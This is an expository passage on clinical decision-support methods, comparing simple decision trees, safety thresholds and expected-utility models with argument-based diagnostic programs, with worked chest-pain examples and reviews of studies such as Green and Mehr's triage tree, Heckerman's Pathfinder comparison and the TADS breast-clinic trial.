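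In their tree, the doctor first looks at the ST segment, a part of the electrocardiogram (the tracing of the heart's electrical activity). If it has changed in a way that suggests ischaemia, the patient goes to coronary care regardless of any other facts. Otherwise, the doctor asks whether chest pain is the patient's main complaint. If it is not, the patient goes to an ordinary bed. If it is, the doctor checks for at least one other warning sign, such as a previous heart attack, the use of nitroglycerin for chest pain, or an abnormal T wave (another part of the tracing). Patients with such a sign go to coronary care, and the rest go to an ordinary bed.

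Green and Mehr originally set out to get doctors to use the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, not to test a tree. The instrument is a formula that turns seven findings into a probability of acute heart disease. In 1984 and 1985, the hospital's trainee doctors had sent 90% of patients with suspected heart disease (97 of 108) to coronary care. Green presented his findings on these decisions and described the instrument at a departmental meeting in November 1987. In July 1988, he and Mehr began a one-year trial in which the doctors had cards with the instrument's probabilities only in alternate weeks.

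The cards made no detectable difference. The doctors sent 17 of 30 patients (57%) to coronary care in weeks with the cards and 31 of 59 (53%) in weeks without them. The rate had already fallen to 56% in the six months before the trial, and it was 64% in the six months afterwards. The doctors were now about as accurate as the instrument without calculating anything. In interviews they could not recall the probabilities, but they could recall the findings behind them. Green and Mehr thought that learning which findings mattered had probably been enough to improve the doctors' decisions.

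To show that this was possible, they scored two simple rules on the data. One was the tree, and the other sent patients to coronary care if they had more than two of the seven findings. Both did as well as the instrument and the doctors.

The original article reports only a retrospective scoring of the tree, but later writers have claimed more for it. Wegwarth, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Smart strategies for doctors and doctors-in-training*, describe it as more accurate than the instrument, and Keller and Katsikopoulos write that doctors accepted it and that it improved on their unaided performance. Only 59 of the 292 patients in the study had an infarct, so one patient changes the share of infarcts caught by almost two percentage points. Green and Mehr could not rule out other explanations for the doctors' improvement, and Hagen attributes some of it to months of informal feedback.

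The instrument's card also reveals a weakness in the tree. It gives these probabilities of acute heart disease for three kinds of patient:

| Patient | Probability on the card | Advice from the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Raised or lowered ST segment, no chest pain, no previous heart attack or nitroglycerin use | 17% | Coronary care |
| Chest pain as the main complaint, no other warning sign | 19% | Ordinary bed |
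| Chest pain, but not as the main complaint; abnormal T wave, previous heart attack and nitroglycerin use | 47% | Ordinary bed |

The tree reaches its decision about the third patient at the second question, so it never gets to the patient's other warning signs. A doctor would probably notice this, but a program that followed the tree automatically would make the mistake every time. The mistake would be less dangerous in the Michigan hospital than on the unwatched ward in our example, because the hospital's ordinary beds also had heart monitors.

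The tree also fixes the balance between the two possible mistakes. If coronary care had only one free bed, a program based on expected utility could assign a lower value to a needless admission, which would raise its 9% threshold. To make a similar adjustment to the tree, somebody would have to change its questions.

*Decision rule improves cardiac triage* reports a test of a different cardiac rule in real use. With the rule, doctors sent 36% of patients without major complications to an observation unit or an unmonitored ward, up from 21% before. Of the 35 patients with major complications, 33 went to a unit with heart monitoring, compared with 8 of 9 before. The rule clearly saved beds, but there were too few complications to show whether it affected safety.

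### When ignoring facts helps

A formula that weights the facts usually gets its weights from past patients. Suppose two findings are equally useful, but by luck one of them predicts infarcts three times as well in the first 20 patients. A formula fitted to those patients will give that finding too much weight and make worse predictions about the next ones. An equal-weight rule is unaffected by the coincidence. Now suppose that one finding really is three times as useful. The equal-weight rule will be wrong however many patients the hospital treats, while the fitted formula will become more accurate as the records grow.

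A decision rule can err because of chance variation in the data, which statisticians call variance, or because its assumptions are wrong, which they call bias. Simple rules tend to have low variance because they require fewer estimates. A simple rule should therefore do best when data are scarce and its assumptions are roughly right.

The comparisons that Keller and Katsikopoulos review mostly support this. Across 30 classification problems, 11 of them medical, the best standard statistical method was right 82% of the time and the best tree 78% when both were trained on 85% of the cases. When both were trained on only 15%, the statistical method was right 76% of the time and the tree 75%.

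Another 20 datasets involved choosing between two options, such as which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. Equal weights did best with the smallest training sets, which contained about 3% of the data. When the methods were trained on half the data, equal weights scored 69%, while regression and a rule that decides on the first fact that separates the options both scored 76%. These scores are averages. In a later study of 51 datasets, the accuracy of the best rule of this type ranged from 40% to 92%.

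Such a rule can match a full calculation, even with plenty of data, if one fact is so informative that all the others together cannot outweigh it. Keller and Katsikopoulos report that this was true of most datasets in the later study. If the card is right, it is not true of the second question in the coronary care tree, because the third patient's other signs are enough to raise the probability to 47%.

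A rule can also perform nearly as well when it reduces quantities to yes or no. Wegwarth and colleagues describe a decision tree for judging whether a child's pneumonia may come from a bacterium that needs a particular type of antibiotic. It has two questions, whether the child is over three and whether the fever has lasted more than two days. The tree identified 72% of the high-risk cases, compared with 75% for a scoring system that used the same two facts in more detail.

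Machine learning has an advantage when there are enough data. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews attempts to predict which of two gambles people will choose. In a 2015 competition with 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models by psychologists and economists tended to beat standard machine learning, and the winning model used a set of heuristics. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning won. With about 10,000 pairs, a neural network beat every existing psychological theory, although a model that combined several classic theories did equally well and needed less data.

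These contests tested predictions of people's choices, so they don't directly show which choices are good. More data has the same effect in both cases, however, so a hospital with 100,000 well-kept records has little reason to expect three questions to be more accurate than a model fitted to those records, though it might still prefer the questions because a nurse can remember them.

### Military checkpoints

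In some hazardous domains, the events that matter most are too rare to provide enough data. Keller and Katsikopoulos built a tree for soldiers who must judge whether an approaching vehicle contains a suicide attacker. They based it on military literature and interviews with German instructors and soldiers with combat experience. They later obtained reports of 1,060 incidents in Afghanistan from 2004 to 2009. In 1,053 of these, the people in the vehicle were not hostile, but 204 civilians were injured or killed. The other seven were successful suicide attacks.

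The soldiers had relied mainly on whether the driver obeyed a signal to stop or slow down. If the driver did not, they almost always escalated, for example from showing a weapon to firing a warning shot, and sometimes to firing at the vehicle. In the tree, the first question is whether there is more than one person in the vehicle. If there is, the soldier classes the vehicle as harmless, because insurgents would be unlikely to use two attackers in one car. A lone driver counts as hostile if they ignore signals or if there is some other sign of a threat, such as a match with an intelligence report.

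Keller and Katsikopoulos then estimated what would have happened in the 1,053 incidents if soldiers had used the tree:

| Type of vehicle | Number of vehicles | Actual casualties | Estimated casualties with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one occupant | 890 | 183 | 0 |
| Lone driver who ignored signals | 74 | 10 | 74 |
| Lone driver who obeyed, no further sign | 85 | 8 | 0 |
| Lone driver who obeyed, further sign | 4 | 3 | 4 |
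| Total | 1,053 | 204 | 78 |

The estimated fall from 204 casualties to 78 depends on two assumptions. One is that soldiers would harm nobody in a vehicle they classed as harmless, even if it kept coming. The other is that every lone driver classed as hostile would become a casualty. This is probably too pessimistic, since only 10 of the 74 who ignored signals actually became casualties.

A low estimate of civilian casualties is not enough to show that the tree is good, because a rule that treated every vehicle as harmless would have reduced the estimate to zero. The tree must also identify attackers. It is unclear whether it would have done so, because the only relevant fact in the reports about the seven attackers is that each was alone. Even if the tree had identified all seven, they would have been 7 of the 85 vehicles classed as hostile, about one in twelve. Whether soldiers should use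 force against twelve drivers to stop one attacker depends on values that the tree does not include.

The answer also depends on how much force they use. In the reports, shots at the vehicle were far more lethal than warning shots and hardly more effective at making drivers comply. Keller and Katsikopoulos therefore see little sense in going beyond a warning shot when the tree classes a vehicle as harmless. They also acknowledge that attackers could defeat the tree by putting two people in the car. Designers could then revise the tree, but they might learn that it needs revising only from an attack.

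Keller and Katsikopoulos chose a tree partly because seven attacks were too few for a statistical model, and they found no expert estimates of the probability of an attack. The tree had a clear practical advantage in speed, because the first question alone settled 84% of the cases.

### Limits on the risk of disaster

A safety threshold is a limit on the probability of a very bad outcome. The program excludes any option that exceeds it, whatever the option's expected utility. Unlike the OaSiS rules for cancer drugs, a safety threshold specifies how probable the harm must be, so it is for decisions where somebody can estimate the probabilities at least roughly. In *Imposing security constraints on agent-based decision support*, Ekenberg, Danielson and Boman (1997) say that maximising expected utility is often useful but not always the most rational rule. Their theory lets a decision maker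 exclude strategies that are too risky.

In a simple version, the program needs two extra numbers: a utility below which an outcome counts as a disaster, and the highest acceptable probability of a disaster. It removes every option that exceeds that probability, then recommends the remaining option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the patient with chest pain has a 7% chance of an infarct. The scores are then:

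Ordinary ward: 0.07 × 30 + 0.93 × 100 = 95.1

Coronary care: 0.07 × 80 + 0.93 × 95 = 93.95

The expected utility rule recommends the ward. But suppose the hospital treats any outcome with a utility below 40 as a disaster and accepts at most a 5% chance of one. An infarct on the ward has a utility of 30 and a probability of 7%, so the program excludes the ward. Every outcome in coronary care has a utility of at least 80, so the program recommends coronary care, even though its expected utility is 1.15 points lower.

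A designer could get the same advice by lowering the utility of an infarct on the ward from 30 to −15, which would make the two options equal at a 5% chance of an infarct instead of 9%. The two methods differ, however, when coronary care becomes less attractive. If an outbreak of infection lowered the value of a needless stay there from 95 to 60, coronary care would score only 61.4. The ward would then have the higher expected utility even with the value of −15, but the threshold would still exclude it.

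Some people may want a rule this firm. Ouerdane, Maudet and Tsoukias, in *Argumentation Theory and Decision Aiding*, point out that asking people how much they would pay for a safer device assumes that money and safety can compensate for each other, which they may never have accepted. In the outbreak, though, a rule this firm would send 93 patients in 100 to a dangerous unit they did not need. A hospital could avoid this by also counting a serious infection as a disaster, but only if someone had thought to include it beforehand.

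In *Catastrophic Risk Evaluation*, Ekenberg, Boman and Linnerooth-Bayer give a more practical reason for looking beyond expected utility. Risks are fairly easy to calculate for frequent, minor losses and much harder for rare catastrophes, where the estimates are poor. A threshold does not remove this difficulty, because it also requires a probability, but it makes the exact severity of the disaster less important. In the chest-pain case, the program would still exclude the ward if an infarct there had any other utility below 40.

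### Objections to thresholds

Anyone who accepts the axioms behind expected utility can object that the threshold contradicts the patient's own preferences. The patient's utilities make coronary care exactly as good as a gamble with an 8.6% chance of an infarct on the ward and a 91.4% chance of the best outcome. The program rejects the ward, where the risk of an infarct is only 7%, and recommends coronary care, which the patient considers as bad as an 8.6% risk. This violates substitutability, the condition that equally good things can replace each other in any decision.

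The objection is sound if the utilities are right. But Ekenberg, Boman and Linnerooth-Bayer argue in *General risk constraints* (2001) that thresholds can partly compensate for the shortcomings of utility theory. One shortcoming in practice is that people may misjudge how bad a disaster would be. If the patient's considered value for an infarct on the ward were 10 instead of 30, the expected utility rule would itself choose coronary care, and the threshold would have corrected a mistake.

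Another objection is that the limits are arbitrary. The hospital has no obvious reason to choose 5% over 4% or 6%. The cut-off of 40 matters less here, since any value from just above 30 up to 80 would give the same advice. Supporters of thresholds can reply that utilities are also matters of judgment, and that a public body can set and defend a limit openly. Engineers already use such limits. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* describes limit lines, on which the acceptable probability of an accident depends on the number of deaths. If the limit were 1 in 1,000 a year for an accident that kills at least one person, a line with a slope of 2 would allow only 1 in 100,000 a year for one that kills at least ten. Mathematicians use a similar device called a chance constraint, which, according to Gamma-Opt's *Chance constraints*, requires a condition to hold with at least a given probability.

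The description of the outcomes can also affect the result. Suppose an analyst divides an infarct on the ward into two equally likely cases, one that staff notice quickly (utility 45) and one that they notice late (utility 15). The average is still 30, so the expected utility of the ward stays at 95.1. But only the second case now counts as a disaster, and its probability is 3.5%, so the program allows the ward. The finer description may well be more accurate, but a designer could also use it to get round the limit. The hospital therefore needs to fix the description of the outcomes along with the limit.

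A tiny change in probability can also reverse the advice. The program recommends the ward when the chance of an infarct is 4.9%, and coronary care when it is 5.1%. The expected utility rule also has a switching point, at 9%, but the two options are equally good there, so a small error makes almost no difference. At 5%, the expected utility is 96.5 for the ward and 94.25 for coronary care, so a small error can lower expected utility by more than two points. The program can reduce the problem by showing how close the case is to the limit and how much expected utility is lost by following the limit, and by leaving borderline cases to the doctor.

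Finally, the limit may exclude every option. If coronary care carried a 6% risk of a fatal infection, both places would exceed the 5% limit. The program needs another rule for such cases. It could recommend the option with the lowest probability of disaster, here coronary care, or report that no option is acceptable and ask a doctor to decide. If there is no time to ask, it needs to default to the first approach, because leaving the patient in the corridor is also risky.

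### Ranges of probability

A doctor may be willing to say that the chance of an infarct is between 3% and 8%, but not that it is 7%. The method in *General risk constraints* accepts such ranges, as well as comparisons, and does not require precise probabilities, costs or utilities.

The program can then check whether its advice is the same across the range. At 3%, the ward scores 97.9 and coronary care 94.55. At 8%, the ward scores 94.4 and coronary care 93.8. The ward has the higher expected utility throughout, so comparing expected utilities does not require a more precise estimate of the risk. Applying the 5% limit does, because the limit falls inside the range. A cautious program would exclude the ward because the risk might exceed 5%, and a permissive one would allow it because the risk might not. Someone has to choose between these policies, and the hospital must also defend that choice.

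More information may remove the need to choose between the threshold and expected utility. If the blood test described earlier is negative, the range of 3% to 8% falls to roughly 0.7% to 1.9%, and the ward is acceptable under both policies. If the test is positive, the range rises to about 20% to 41%, and both favour coronary care.

When the range is wider, the limit can decide a case that expected utility cannot. Suppose the doctor can say only that the chance of an infarct is between 6% and 15%. The ward has the higher expected utility at the lower end of that range, and coronary care does at the upper end. But the whole range is above the 5% limit, so even the permissive program excludes the ward.

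Utilities can be ranges too. If the patient's utility for an infarct on the ward is between 20 and 50, it may be unclear whether the infarct counts as a disaster. Another blood test would not resolve this, so the doctor would have to ask the patient.

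## Accuracy of advice and its effect on users' decisions

Fox thought that rough estimates were good enough for much of medicine, as they often are in the chest-pain case, and that builders of decision support systems worried too much about precise numbers. He and others tested this by comparing programs that use exact probabilities with programs that use coarser information. But accurate advice helps a patient only if the doctor acts on it, so in a second kind of study, researchers compare the decisions doctors make with and without a program.

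### Rules and probabilities on the same patients

In 1980, Fox, Barber and Bardhan took the records of about 400 patients whom doctors had reliably diagnosed with one of five gastrointestinal conditions. They built two diagnostic programs. One used Bayes' rule and a table of how often each symptom occurred with each condition. The other used rules without numbers, like the one about weight loss in elderly patients. Fox and Krause report that both were right about 70% of the time, and that the rule-based program requested only half of the available symptom data. They add that 70% is not a poor result in this field, because diagnoses based only on a patient's history are often much less accurate.

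The study was too small to show that the two methods were equally good. If all 400 patients served as test cases, and only one program was right on 80 of them, chance alone could easily produce a difference of four percentage points in either direction. The study could therefore have missed a real advantage of that size.

Needing half the data is useful in practice, since questions take time and some tests are unpleasant. But the program may have needed less data because of how it chose its questions, not because it did without numbers. The probabilistic program used all the data it was given. Programs that use probabilities can also choose their questions, as Pathfinder later did, so a fairer comparison would have let both programs stop early.

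The task was also easier than a doctor's. Every patient had one of the five conditions, so neither program could get a diagnosis wrong by leaving out the patient's actual condition.

According to Parsons and Fox, O'Neil and Glowinski used a different measure, ROC analysis, to compare a partly qualitative procedure with a probabilistic one on data about the admission of 140 patients to a coronary care unit. The partly qualitative procedure did at least as well. ROC analysis measures how well a method ranks patients. The analyst moves the cut-off for admission from strict to lenient and, at each point, records the share of patients with infarcts that the method admits and the share of other patients it admits unnecessarily.

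Two methods that rank patients in the same order get the same ROC result, even if only one of them produces probabilities. Suppose that three patients have a 5%, 15% and 40% chance of an infarct, and that a program that counts arguments gives them scores of 1, 2 and 3. With the probabilities, the hospital can apply its 9% threshold and send the second and third patients to coronary care. It can also use the scores, but to choose a cutoff it first has to check what proportion of past patients with each score had an infarct, which converts the scores into probabilities.

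### Different calculations from the same numbers

Fox later concluded that the method of reasoning often matters less than the knowledge it uses. Fox and colleagues had simulated complex decision tasks with rule-based, Bayesian and neural-network models, and found that the models reproduced people's behaviour about equally well. Individual people differed from one another more than the models did. The simulations were meant to describe human decisions, so they do not show which method gives the best advice.

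In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, Heckerman (2013) kept the knowledge the same and changed only the calculation. The experiment used an early version of Pathfinder that covered 51 lymph node diseases. The program originally combined evidence by a method loosely based on Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability for representing degrees of belief. Heckerman and his colleagues later replaced this method with Bayes' rule without telling Nathwani, who was testing the program. After a few cases, Nathwani asked what they had done and called the new version fantastic.

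For the formal test, Heckerman compared three methods, all using the probabilities Nathwani had supplied. "Simple Bayes" applied Bayes' rule, assuming that findings are independent of one another in patients with a given disease. The "odds-likelihood" method, a relative of certainty factors, assumed that findings are also independent in patients without that disease. The third was the original method based on Dempster–Shafer theory.

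Heckerman chose 26 cases at random from those that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, with no two sharing a diagnosis. A trainee pathologist examined the tissue and entered the features she saw. Nathwani received the list and gave his probability for each disease. He then saw the three methods' results in random order, rated each from 0 to 10 and gave his probabilities again. From these final probabilities and Nathwani's utilities, Heckerman worked out the best diagnosis for each case and the expected harm of choosing a different one. He dropped two cases and weighted the other 24 by how common their diseases are.

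| Method | Agreed with the best diagnosis | Average extra harm, in micromorts | Nathwani's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 17 of 24 | 831 | 8.52 |
| Odds-likelihood | 17 of 24 | 831 | 7.33 |
| Based on Dempster–Shafer theory | 12 of 24 | 10,587 | 0.03 |

The third method left the average patient worse off than simple Bayes did by almost 10,000 micromorts, which is about as bad as an extra 1% risk of dying. Heckerman suspects the main reason was its treatment of evidence against a disease. Suppose two findings each give a disease a belief of 0.5. The method combines them as 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the patient also has a finding that never occurs in that disease, the belief should fall to zero, but the method leaves it at 0.75. Fox's symbolic procedure avoids this fault because a single argument can eliminate an option. The fault would reappear in any argument-based program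 whose designers wrote down only the reasons in favour of each diagnosis.

The other two methods chose equally good diagnoses but assigned them different probabilities. Heckerman explains this with three diseases that start out equally likely. Each finding occurs in 80% of patients with the first disease, 60% with the second and 20% with the third. After ten such findings, simple Bayes gives the first disease a probability of about 95%. The odds-likelihood method gives it about 57% and the second disease about 43%. Both methods rank the first disease highest, but a doctor who sees 57% might order another biopsy that would seem unnecessary at 95%.

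In five of the 24 cases, Nathwani preferred the odds-likelihood result to that of simple Bayes, the more confident method. Heckerman attributes this to overlapping findings, whose shared evidence both methods counted more than once. This made simple Bayes overconfident, while the odds-likelihood method's tendency to blur differences partly cancelled the error.

All three methods are numerical, so the experiment does not compare numerical methods with ones that use arguments. The standard was Nathwani's own judgment, and he had also supplied the probabilities and utilities. Heckerman defends this standard on the grounds that a patient can do badly even after a good decision. The experiment therefore shows which method came closest to what Nathwani thought best, but not whether he was right. It does refute a claim Heckerman had heard at several conferences, that the choice of method makes no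 difference in large real systems.

### What maximising expected utility added

Heckerman also used the probabilities from simple Bayes to compare choosing the most likely disease with choosing the diagnosis that had the highest expected utility. Choosing by expected utility reduced the average extra harm from 831 to 811 micromorts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In this study Nathwani was willing to pay $10 to avoid one micromort, so a gain of 20 micromorts, if real, would be worth $200 per patient. Working out his utilities took about 20 hours, which a busy laboratory could recover quickly. With only 24 cases, however, the true gain could be zero or much more than 20 micromorts.

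Heckerman gives reasons to expect a small gain in this field. The trainee had entered every important feature, and in 20 of the 24 cases at least 95% of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and outlook. This left little uncertainty, so the utilities had little room to change the diagnosis. The utilities also seldom made an unlikely disease the best diagnosis.

In the chest-pain case, by contrast, a program that considered only the most likely condition would send the patient to the ward and lose 3.25 points of expected utility. Utilities therefore matter most when someone must act before tests settle the diagnosis, and when one mistake is much worse than the other. Both situations are common in emergencies.

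### Rare diseases and false zeros

In the two cases that Heckerman dropped, Nathwani found the lists of features confusing, and simple Bayes and the odds-likelihood method both gave every disease a probability of zero. This can happen if an expert says that a finding never occurs in a disease. Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so a single zero rules the disease out regardless of the other evidence. *Studies of Pathfinder Diagnostic Performance* lists incorrect zeros as the cause of misdiagnosis in 10% of cases. It also reports that a full network, which included the dependencies between features, did better than simple Bayes.

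Rounding a small probability down to zero can reverse a diagnosis. Suppose that diseases A and B are equally likely until the pathologist notices a feature that occurs in one in 1,000 patients with A and one in 10,000 with B. A is now ten times as likely as B. If the expert had rounded the first figure down to zero, an error of only a tenth of a percentage point, the program would exclude A and favor B.

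Rounding may also explain why simple categories of probability fail for rare diseases. Chard (1991), in *Qualitative Probability versus Quantitative Probability in Clinical Diagnosis*, simulated the symptoms of a case of pelvic infection and applied Bayes' rule using either exact probabilities or only two or three categories, such as "likely" and "unlikely". The categories worked almost as well as the exact figures for conditions with a prior probability of at least 20%, but conditions with a prior probability of 3% or less were "completely ignored".

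Fox and Krause use this result to support qualitative methods. They infer that a symbolic system would be at no disadvantage as long as designers could ensure that it picked up the less common conditions. This requirement is demanding in a hazardous domain. Chard himself concludes more narrowly that categories are acceptable only when the diseases of interest are fairly common. His experiment also did not test arguments, because both versions used Bayes' rule.

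*An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* compares two programs for finding out why a car will not start. One used a conventional network with numerical probabilities. The other used a scheme developed by Moisés Goldszmidt and Judea Pearl, which keeps only the order of magnitude of each probability. The simpler scheme identified the true fault as well as the numerical one did, but its performance became significantly worse when the prior probabilities of the faults were above 3%.

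An invented example shows why such a scheme can cope with rare faults. Each rank stands for a factor of 100, so a flat battery, with a probability of about 1 in 100, has rank 1, and a broken starter motor, at about 1 in 10,000, has rank 2. The driver then notices that the headlights are bright. This might happen once in 10,000 times with a flat battery, so it adds 2 to the battery's rank. It is normal with a broken starter, so it adds nothing to the starter's rank. The totals are now 3 for the battery and 2 for the starter, and the lower total marks the more likely fault. The program can favour the rarer fault because it never reduced that fault's probability to zero. The ranks are too coarse for common faults, since probabilities of 40% and 15% would both round to rank 0.

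A program can therefore find rare faults without exact probabilities, provided it records roughly how rare they are, which a simple count of arguments does not do. Parsons and Fox also cite a 1996 study by Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues on how sensitive probabilistic networks are to imprecise numbers. They take it as confirming that practical decisions do not depend on precise data, but that is equally a reason to use rough probabilities.

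### Why average accuracy can mislead

Most of these comparisons would barely be affected if a program failed to recognise a rare disease. Suppose that 1,000 patients come to a hospital with chest pain and ten of them have a torn aorta, which is often fatal without rapid surgery. Program A never considers a torn aorta, but correctly diagnoses 72% of the other 990 patients. Program B correctly diagnoses 70% of those patients and also recognises eight of the ten tears.

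| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 713 | 701 |
| Accuracy | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| Missed aortic tears | 10 | 2 |
| Other mistakes | 277 | 297 |

Program A is more accurate, but few doctors would prefer it. If the penalty is 50 points for a missed tear and 2 for any other mistake, A's penalties total 1,054 points and B's total 694. A study of 400 such patients would include about four tears, so missing all of them would lower a program's accuracy by only one percentage point.

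Weighting mistakes by the harm they do, as Heckerman did, corrects the ranking. Researchers can use expected utility this way to evaluate any program, including one that reasons by arguments. Someone must still supply the utilities, and a supporter of Fox's approach could reasonably dispute them. But counting all mistakes equally also assigns utilities, and in this example it gives a missed tear the same weight as a needless course of antacids.

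Weighting does not remove the shortage of cases. In Heckerman's study, simple Bayes chose the best diagnosis in most cases, but a few wrong diagnoses did a great deal of extra harm. The standard deviation of the extra harm was 4,078 micromorts, about five times the average. Another serious mistake, in a fairly common disease, could have changed the result considerably. To test a program on rare dangers, researchers have to seek out patients who had them, because a random sample will contain too few.

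### A trial with breast cancer specialists

A program can give excellent advice and still have no effect on its users' decisions. Even on paper, the probability cards in Green and Mehr's hospital made no detectable difference to doctors. Patkar, Hurt and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services*, cite a review of 37 randomised trials of programs for managing disease. The programs made practitioners more likely to follow guidelines in 23 trials, but the other 14 did not show this benefit.

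Fox's group evaluated several of its argument-based programs. Parsons and Fox say that an evaluation by Walton showed that CAPSULE, which advised general practitioners on prescribing drugs, had significant value. Patkar and colleagues, who include Fox, report promising results from programs for assessing inherited risk from a family history of breast or ovarian cancer, finding abnormalities in mammograms, and choosing chemotherapy doses for children with leukaemia. Each of these programs dealt with one isolated decision.

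Patkar and colleagues used PROforma to build TADS and find out whether a program could help with a series of connected decisions. TADS is for the clinics where British hospitals assess patients with possible breast cancer by examination, imaging and tissue samples. It covers how high the patient's genetic risk is, which images to take, how to take a tissue sample, and what to do next. Its arguments come from published guidelines. It marks recommended options with a green tick and the others with a red cross, and the doctor can read the arguments behind each mark or choose an option that TADS doesn't recommend.

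The researchers wrote 15 imaginary cases based on real patients at Guy's Hospital in London. They approached 36 breast specialists, and 24 took part. Each specialist worked through five cases with the program's advice and five different cases without it, making all four decisions for every patient. The researchers balanced the order of the two conditions and the sets of cases, so that neither practice nor an easier set would favour the program. This gave 120 cases with advice and 120 without.

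A panel of four senior consultants decided what the guidelines recommended in each case and which departures from them could harm a patient. For example, the panel considered it potentially harmful to forgo a tissue sample from a suspicious lump because the images looked normal, but not to refer a low-risk patient to a geneticist.

| Cases with at least one | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
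| Departure from the guidelines | 60 of 120 | 16 of 120 |
| Potentially harmful departure | 16 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| Potentially harmful departure after which the patient was discharged | 10 of 120 | 1 of 120 |

These differences are much too large to be due to chance. Before trying computerised decision support, 6 of the 24 specialists agreed that it would benefit patient care in these clinics, and 16 agreed afterwards.

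### What the trial can say about arguments

This trial did not test the program's accuracy, because the advice was correct by design. The consultants who set the standard had also reviewed the program's knowledge base, and its recommendations matched theirs in all 15 cases. A specialist could have scored perfectly by choosing the options with green ticks and reading nothing else. The trial does show that specialists accept good advice most of the time.

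The perfect match also means that every departure in the cases with advice occurred because a specialist either chose to go against the program or did not notice its recommendation. This happened at least once in 16 of the 120 cases. The results do not show whether the specialists had read the arguments, either in these cases or in those where they followed the advice.

Patkar and colleagues acknowledge that using simulated patients makes their results "indicative rather than definitive". A real clinic has interruptions and missing information. But they also gave the specialists a clear display of all the relevant facts even when the advice was switched off, and required them to make every decision. Specialists in an ordinary clinic might make more mistakes without advice, so the program could also be more useful there than the trial suggests.

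Like the prescribing and family-history programs, TADS is evidence for argument-based decision support, but this trial compared it with no advice, so the results can't show that arguments are better than probabilities and utilities. A program that calculated expected utility and displayed the same green ticks might have done just as well, and the gain may have come from the ticks alone.

To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign specialists to four versions of the same program. The first would give no advice, the second would give only a recommendation, the third would add the arguments for and against it, and the fourth would add the probabilities and utilities. If all three kinds of advice improved decisions equally, the theory behind the program would matter little to users' decisions, though it might still be useful to the designers.

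Such a trial would have to be large to detect the worst mistakes. Patkar and colleagues could measure potentially harmful decisions with 120 cases in each condition because about one in eight cases contained such a decision when users had no advice. If a fatal mistake happened once in 1,000 cases, a group of 120 would most likely contain none, with or without the program. Researchers could instead select difficult cases, as they would to test accuracy on rare diseases.

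Some of those cases should be ones the program gets wrong, to test Fox's view that doctors can overrule advice more easily when they can read the reasons for it. The TADS trial included no such cases.

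## Accountability and human control compared

Fox's belief that readable reasons help people overrule bad advice began as a criticism of expected utility. Fox and Krause wrote that people want decision aids to be "accountable to, and hence controllable by, human users", and that expected utility meets this need poorly. Users find it hard to relate numbers for evidence, costs and preferences to the ordinary reasons for a decision. They also cannot easily tell what would follow if they chose an option other than the highest-scoring one. In the chest-pain case, a doctor who wants to send the patient to the ward learns that this would lose 3.25 points of expected utility, but she cannot tell from that number alone whether she is risking a death or a few needless tests.

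The word "hence" needs evidence of its own, since a program can be accountable without being controllable.

### What a supervisor must be able to examine

In 1990, Fox listed what a supervisor or auditor should be able to examine. With examples from the chest-pain case, the list is as follows:

- Options: the choices that exist, here coronary care and the ward.
- Data: the information that might bear on the choice, such as the heart tracing.
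- Assumptions: for example, that coronary care has a free bed and that the tracing is reliable.
- Conclusions: what the program infers from the data, such as a 15% risk of an infarct.
- Goals: what the decision is supposed to achieve.
- Methods: what justifies the way the program is making the decision, when that procedure applies, and how reliable and complete it is.

Fox also wanted a skilled supervisor to have overriding control "where it is practical and appropriate". This leaves open what a designer should do when such control is not practical, for example when a decision takes a tenth of a second.

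An expected utility model meets most of these requirements. The influence diagram shows the options, the data and many of the assumptions, and the utilities express the goal more exactly than most arguments could. Fox's objection is therefore mainly about whether people can understand what they find in the model. Programs that use arguments can also fail to meet the requirements. In Fred Smith's case, the rule for combining the arguments put duodenal ulcer first, and few doctors reading the arguments would have thought to examine that rule.

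### Finding the number that matters

Defenders of expected utility can reply that a numerical model states every assumption it uses, so a user can change one and see what happens. Analysts call this sensitivity analysis. Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2008), in *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits*, show how to compute, among other things, the range over which a number can vary before a different option becomes best. For our patient with a 15% chance of an infarct, the ranges are:

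| Input | Value used | Coronary care stays best if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an infarct | 15% | above 9% |
| Utility of an infarct on the ward | 30 | below 52 |
| Utility of an infarct in coronary care | 80 | above 58 |
| Utility of a needless stay in coronary care | 95 | above 91 |

The advice is most sensitive to the utility of a needless stay. Lowering that utility by 4 points reverses the advice, while either of the other two would have to change by more than 20. A doctor who knows that an infection is spreading in coronary care can see that she should question that number. A list of arguments for and against would not show her this.

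These ranges apply to one number at a time. If the probability were 12% and the utility of a needless stay were 93, both would be within their ranges, but the ward would score higher than coronary care, at 91.6 against 91.4. Sensitivity analysis also covers only what is in the model, which leaves out the possibility of a torn aorta.

A program can also explain its advice without showing any numbers. Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1988), in *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, noted that human analysts give doctors useful, intuitive explanations of decision trees, while computers had difficulty doing so without mathematics. Their program turns the comparison between two options into English text that justifies the one with the higher expected utility. For our patient, the justification might be that an infarct is unlikely, but having one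 on the ward would be far worse than a needless stay in coronary care. Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues, in *The Use of a Heuristic Problem-Solving Hierarchy to Facilitate the Explanation*, worked on a similar problem in Pathfinder, which chose questions efficiently but in a way that was hard to justify to pathologists.

This work answers much of Fox's objection, since any doctor can follow the argument in the sentence about our patient. But that sentence leaves out the figure of 95, which the doctor might want to dispute, so a program should also let her see the numbers. Langlotz and colleagues suggested that such explanations "may be more persuasive" to clinicians than those produced by decision analysis or symbolic methods alone, though this is an advantage only when the advice is right.

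### Tracing one wrong recommendation

Suppose a woman with diabetes comes to the hospital short of breath. She has some chest pain, but it is not her main complaint, and her ST segment is normal. A program recommends admitting her to the ward, where she has a heart attack. Diabetes can make the pain of a heart attack less noticeable, and the program's designers did not allow for this.

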